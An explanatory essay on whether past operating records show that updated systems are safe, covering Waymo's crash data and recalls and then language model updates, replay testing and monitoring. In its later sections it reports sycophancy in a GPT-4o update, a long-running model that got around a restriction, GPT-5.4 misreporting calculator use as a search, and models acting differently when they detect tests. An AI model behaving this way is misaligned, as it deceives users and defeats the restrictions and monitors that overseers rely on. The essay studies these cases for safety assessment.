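Waymo, a self-driving taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the mileage and crash rates of its driverless cars every few months. Outsiders can therefore check its argument from operating history, which is rarely possible for a sensor or a medical device. But Waymo keeps updating the software, so the miles were driven on many versions.

### The 275 million miles

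Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. For a fleet with no deaths to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, it needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

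This is the 3/*L* rule with miles instead of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries requires 3.9 million injury-free miles.

Real fleets have crashes, which raises the number of miles needed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. They conclude that developers cannot show their cars are safe by test-driving alone.

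The estimate of 11 billion miles depends heavily on the assumption that the fleet has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Suppose it has 80% fewer. To show that it is safer than human drivers, it has to drive 578 million miles with at most two deaths, by the multiplier for a record with two failures, and it has about an 87% chance of doing so. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also criticises estimates in the billions from RAND, the carmaker Volvo and the self-driving technology supplier Mobileye, because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The website Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, but its correction only raises RAND's figure of 275 million miles to 291 million.

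### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is almost RAND's figure, but the record includes at least one death. *Data* (2026), a news article on Waymo's results in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

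At the national human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would have produced about three deaths. With one death, the 95% upper bound is 1.75, which is still above the human rate. To bring the bound down to 1.09, Waymo would need a total of 435 million miles with no further deaths. It would get there in about April 2027 if it keeps adding 50 million miles a quarter, the pace reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

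Waymo has driven far more miles than it needs as evidence about injuries. The table uses the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026 that Waymo reports on its safety website. The intervals come from applying Waymo's stated method, an exact Poisson calculation, to the approximate number of crashes.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
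|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 (0.60 to 0.83) | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.38) | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.04) | 0.23 | 94% |

The last row rests on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 50 expected from human drivers.

Waymo calculates the human rates from police crash reports and traffic volumes in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

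Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it doesn't affect the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers now on those streets.

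Waymo's injury figures also look better because its cars often drive empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, based on data from California. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver in it. This probably explains little of the difference from human drivers, because airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is in the car, are also 82% lower.

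Other studies found similar reductions. In an earlier comparison over 56.7 million miles, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted, Waymo found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', as Clubic notes.

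### Which software drove those miles

Waymo adds all its miles together as the record of one "Waymo Driver", but the fleet now runs two generations of the driving system, each with many software releases. Phoenix accounts for 80.6 million of the 220.6 million miles and Atlanta for only 5.4 million. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its five cities gets significant snow, so the record provides no evidence for these two classes of an operational profile.

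Waymo (2025) lists four data files in its release notes. They cover miles by location, individual crashes and comparisons with human drivers, but none breaks the miles down by software release.

A strict assessor would restart the count of miles at every release. Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), so a version that ran for nine weeks would drive 18 million miles. Human drivers would have about 70 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 13 at their usual rate. That is enough driving to show that a version causes fewer injuries than human drivers. But 18 million miles without a death only rule out a death rate above 17 per 100 million miles, 15 times the human rate.

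Combining data from different versions gives a longer record but can hide a bad release. If one version had doubled the injury rate for those nine weeks, the 13 extra crashes would have raised Waymo's overall rate only from 0.71 to 0.77 per million miles, which is well within the 95% interval.

Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to decide whether its cars are ready, and treats its crash data as a check afterwards. On this view, miles driven on earlier software show that the company's way of judging releases has worked so far, and they don't have to prove that a new release is safe. This argument is reasonable and resembles relying on a supplier's record of harmless changes. It has a similar weakness, because a process that has usually worked can still approve a bad release.

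Some evidence suggests that later software is no worse. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Subtracting one of Waymo's reports from the next gives a rough check. The overall injury rate fell from 0.71 per million miles in the report to March 2026 to 0.67 in the report to June, according to El Español. These rates imply about 25 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million. The 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.73, so chance could explain the apparent improvement but not the advantage over human drivers.

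### The school bus recall

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains how one software release caused this.

Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The feature had not caused this before the change, so its earlier record was no evidence of how it would work with the new predictions. An impact analysis would have had to trace those predictions to every function that used them.

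The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo found the first case on 22 September. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The fleet drove roughly 18 million miles with the fault, so it received about one citation per 1.5 million miles, which is close to the rate at which Waymo's cars have injury crashes. The injury statistics include none of these cases because nobody was hurt.

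*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reports that Waymo, when asked about the investigation, pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. A low overall injury rate is no evidence that the cars stop for school buses. NHTSA instead inferred from the fleet's high weekly mileage that similar incidents had probably already happened without being reported.

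Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised aggregate safety figures for this reason. According to Infobae, he thinks they can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a reply to Ladkin on the system safety mailing list, he argued that net failure rates are not all that matters, and pointed to "risk hot-spots" such as negligent driving and risk that moves from one group to another. For example, a fleet could injure far fewer people overall than human drivers do and still put children crossing in front of a school bus at greater risk.

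### After the fix

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer said the company believed its updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But by 1 December, Austin's school district had already recorded another citation since the fix.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to a preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The November update could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. An assessor must therefore treat the remote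 staff as part of the system and record changes to their training or instructions as well as to the software.

The August release may not explain all the earlier cases either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six cases there since May, three months before the release.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). To judge that reply, one would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met since March and what share of violations lead to a citation.

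### Floods, freeways and hand signals

Waymo has since filed four more recalls. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes the one over flooded roads, and Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes the first one over freeways. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the latest two.

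| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for flooded roads but didn't always stop |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered closed freeway construction zones, at least 13 times |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes, 11 times between 1 October and 9 November |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off, and crashed, after losing sight of an officer who had signalled it to stop |

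The flood recall covered both generations of the driving system, so the newer generation's record would not have been independent evidence that the older one was safe.

The freeway faults show that a good record on one type of road is weak evidence about another. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. It paused the service in May 2026 because of the construction zones and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Its record on city streets remained good throughout this period.

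In one of the incidents behind the ban, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, so their failures may come in clusters. The Poisson intervals assume independent crashes, so they would be too narrow if clusters like this one led to injuries.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla also publishes safety figures, but mostly for cars in which a human driver supervises the software and can take over. These figures therefore measure the software and the driver together, just as the Therac-20's safety record reflected both its software and its protective circuits. Suppose supervised cars have one serious crash every 5 million miles, and drivers fail to correct one dangerous error in 100. Without the drivers, the software would have a serious crash every 50,000 miles.

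Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may leave it off in difficult conditions. If they do, comparing its crash rate with that of all human driving makes the software look safer than it is. Records of when drivers took over would be more useful. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can study each takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed without it.

Waymo's driverless miles avoid this problem, though remote assistants still help the cars. Tesla can't simply use its record from supervised driving as evidence for the Cybercab, its robotaxi. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

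### What regulators ask for after an update

NHTSA does not approve vehicle systems before they go into use, so a company can release new driving software without first showing the agency how many miles that software has driven. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The school bus inquiry examines field data after an update, but it began almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix.

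David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, thinks current data collection isn't good enough for monitoring a large expansion, Infobae reports. Crash reports also leave out violations, such as those around school buses, unless someone is hurt or something is damaged.

California's DMV won't let Waymo's driverless cars return to the state's freeways until the company shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This is a better test than total mileage, because most freeway miles contain no construction. To support a claim that its cars enter at most one closed zone in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need 3,000 error-free encounters, all with the corrected software. It could collect some of them with safety drivers on board, as long as it counted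 every takeover that prevented an error as a failure.

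## What past deployment shows about an updated AI model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, build up operating history much faster than self-driving cars do. People query them billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). But developers replace these models every few months, so much of that history comes from versions that people no longer use.

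### What counts as a version

A proven-in-use argument requires the same software in the past and the future. For a language model, that means more than the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The answers also depend on:

- the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation;
- filters that block certain requests or answers;
- tools the model can use, such as a web browser;
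- the serving software, which runs the model and picks each word from the probabilities it calculates.

In August 2025, faults in the serving infrastructure alone made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 initially went to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

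Anthropic also exposed an older compiler fault in August 2025, when it removed a workaround it had added in December 2024 for a related problem. It believed it had fixed the cause of that problem, but without the workaround the software sometimes picked from the wrong words. The workaround had hidden this fault for eight months, much as the Therac-20's protective circuits hid its editing fault.

The model was called Sonnet 4 throughout, so its name did not identify the version. A customer that builds on another company's model has even less control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may change the model without notice, so the customer can't assume that the configuration it assessed will stay fixed.

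Some faults of this kind are easy to catch. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates customer conversations before it releases a change. The simulation caught a serving configuration that lacked the component that reads the model's tool requests. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. A batch with no failures only rules out failure rates above 3%, but a missing component like this one probably causes failures far more often.

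### What a billion conversations can show

An ordinary program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can get a safe answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. The earlier formula for the probability of failure on demand therefore needs a probability *q*(*d*) for each input *d*:

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{d \in D} \Pr(d)\,q(d)$$

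Angell and colleagues show how low these probabilities can be without reaching zero. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled randomly, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The 3/*n* rule still works for such a model if the conversations are independent and come from a stable mix of inputs. Suppose a developer searches a billion conversations with one version and finds no case of a particular harm. An audit suggests that the search detects 10% of cases. With the earlier correction for unreported failures, the 95% bound is

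$$\frac{3}{0.1 \times 10^9} = 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or 3 cases in 100 million conversations. This is a strong result, though a service with a billion conversations a month could still have 30 cases a month.

The bound applies to that version and that mix of conversations. If only 1,000 of the billion were about drug doses, the bound for those conversations is 3/(0.1 × 1,000), or 3%. A hospital that wants to use the model only for drug doses can't rely on the other 999,999,000 conversations as evidence.

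The bound also depends on the search detecting 10% of cases. If it detects only 1%, the bound rises to 3 in 10 million. A harm that happens after the conversation ends may leave nothing in the text to detect.

### Why the bound does not pass to the next model

An engineer who changes one module of an ordinary program can try to show that the change leaves the others unaffected, but this isn't possible with a retrained language model, because training adjusts weights that the model uses for many unrelated subjects. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude that engineers can't do a detailed impact analysis of retraining and have to revalidate the whole system. They consider proven in use the cheapest and easiest of five ways to meet safety standards with machine learning. But proven in use requires exactly the same program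 file and processor, so a retrained model doesn't qualify.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that updating a model can alter behaviour nobody meant to change. The model had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

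OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and by 27 April something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. The next day it began returning to the previous version.

The record of earlier versions could not have revealed the new version's flattery, which came from new training. A trial with a small number of users didn't reveal it either, because those users liked the model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably not have revealed it, because people tend to rate flattering answers highly.

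### New uses, longer tasks and recognisable tests

Users change what they ask for as models improve. OpenAI says that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more in 2025 than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. An operating record from 2024 would therefore have contained relatively few of the conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

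Attackers change their requests deliberately, and even ordinary rewording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. One request had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but one of its rewordings had a 19% chance. Sending that rewording ten times would give an 88% chance of at least one harmful answer.

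Long tasks create conditions that short conversations don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it found a way around the restriction after about an hour. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused access.

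The earlier models therefore had a clean record partly because they gave up early, so that record was not evidence that the restrictions would hold against a more persistent model. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Even a billion short conversations give no evidence of how a model will behave in the tenth hour of a task, just as running a system that is restarted every week gives no evidence of how it will behave after 5,965 hours of continuous operation.

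A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that this has already affected some test results. Operating history largely avoids the problem because it comes from real conversations. But a new model has none, so its developer has to rely on tests that the model may recognise.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can make its tests more realistic by running a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

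1. Choose conversations at random from recent ChatGPT use, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use another model to count both new and known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the prediction.

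OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. They fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, but used a method they had updated after the model's release. Across the predictions for three models, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

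The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay and the real service. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests the mix of requests changed little between the two models, at least for these kinds of misbehaviour.

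The model also rarely recognised replays as tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests.

Replay gives weaker evidence about rare harms than the billion conversations do. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit is about 170 times the bound of 3 in 100 million. With the same 10% detection rate, the developer would have to replay a billion conversations to get the same bound for the new model. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

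The method also replaces only one answer, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model. For long tasks, the developer has to simulate the tools as well, because letting an untested model repeat old actions on live systems could do damage. OpenAI tried this with 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that second model had access to the original files and past tool responses, an automated judge could hardly tell the imitation from the real thing.

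Outside assessors usually can't see a developer's conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to help an independent assessor, though people who share their conversations publicly probably leave out the most sensitive ones.

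### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict harms too rare to appear in a test. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each request, even if the model never gives one during the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

If *p*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, they find that

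$$-\log p(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | Source |
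|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test would still learn that some are likely after release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models. They used up to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

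Measuring such small probabilities can take a very large number of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then multiply each answer's count by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a case. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, but only somebody with access to the model's weights can use it.

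Both methods measure the new model, so they don't depend on its predecessor's good record. But the forecasts assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test. A forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would cover a million times as many, and the effect of a small error in *k* would grow with the size of that jump.

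### Releasing in stages and monitoring

A developer can also start collecting a new record while few people use the new model. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day and gives 1% of them to the new version. If the developer again detects 10% of cases and finds none in the first day, the upper bound on the rate is 3 in 100,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, about 100 cases will occur that day, compared with about 10,000 under a full release, and the developer should detect about ten of the 100.

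A trial of an updated model works only if the developer measures the right thing, which OpenAI didn't do in its trial of GPT-4o. Faults that affect a small share of answers are also easy to miss. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, but it missed the August faults in testing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and reduces the success rate on those from 90% to 60%. The overall success rate falls only from 90% to 89.76%. A developer would need to grade about 250,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking directly whether requests are reaching the right servers would be much easier. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the live service, which should also catch faults that appear after the staged release has ended.

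Monitoring can prevent harm as well as record it. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a task. It follows the whole task because a sequence of steps can do something unacceptable even if each step looks harmless. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones had. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity.

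OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It didn't say how many tasks the model had carried out, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The monitor can also hide the model's errors, as the Therac-20's interlocks hid software errors, unless OpenAI counts how often the monitor intervenes.

### The case for carrying over part of the record

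Successive models often share training methods, data and developers, so we should expect their behaviour to be related. The best evidence for counting part of an earlier model's record towards its successor comes from OpenAI's attempt to make better predictions than that record gives. Williams and colleagues compared their replay with the prediction that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the preceding model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. For nine kinds, the rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between the two models.

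An assessor could use this similarity without assuming that the new model is just as safe. If a harm is at most *k* times as common in the new model, the old bound becomes

$$\text{new rate} \le k \times \frac{3}{r\,n}$$

where *n* is the number of conversations with the old model and *r* is the share of cases the developer detects. With *k* = 10, the billion conversations would still support a claim of at most 3 cases in 10 million. That is far better than replay can do, so even a cautious choice of *k* would make the old record valuable.

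Choosing a value for *k* is hard to justify. OpenAI could compare rates only for misbehaviour common enough to measure, and a harm nobody has seen may not follow the same pattern. If the old model couldn't do something harmful and the new one can, no value of *k* is large enough. The long-running model's persistence was a change of this kind.

New models can also be worse. OpenAI reported that in tests before release, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI's search for new misbehaviour covered three updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and one of them introduced the calculator trick. Three updates are too few to estimate how often this happens, since the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Under Salako and colleagues' method, an assessor would need good evidence that updates rarely do harm before using the old model's record to shorten the new model's testing.

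OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with major models, include tests built from real requests that made earlier models misbehave. These tests are useful for checking whether a known problem has returned, but they are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves overall. Williams and colleagues found that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the tests predicted the direction of change only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while replay was right 92% of the time.

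Safety cases for AI models also often argue that a new system is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing system was often never formally certified. The argument then has the same weakness as a 510(k) submission that relies on a poor predicate device.

An earlier model's failures are easier to use in evaluating a new model than its successes, because a developer can test the new model for a known failure without assuming the two are alike. OpenAI turned its long-running model's failures into new tests, and says that improving results on them led to safer behaviour in use. To rely on the earlier model's successes, a developer has to show how similar the two models are in the situations where there are no failures to compare.
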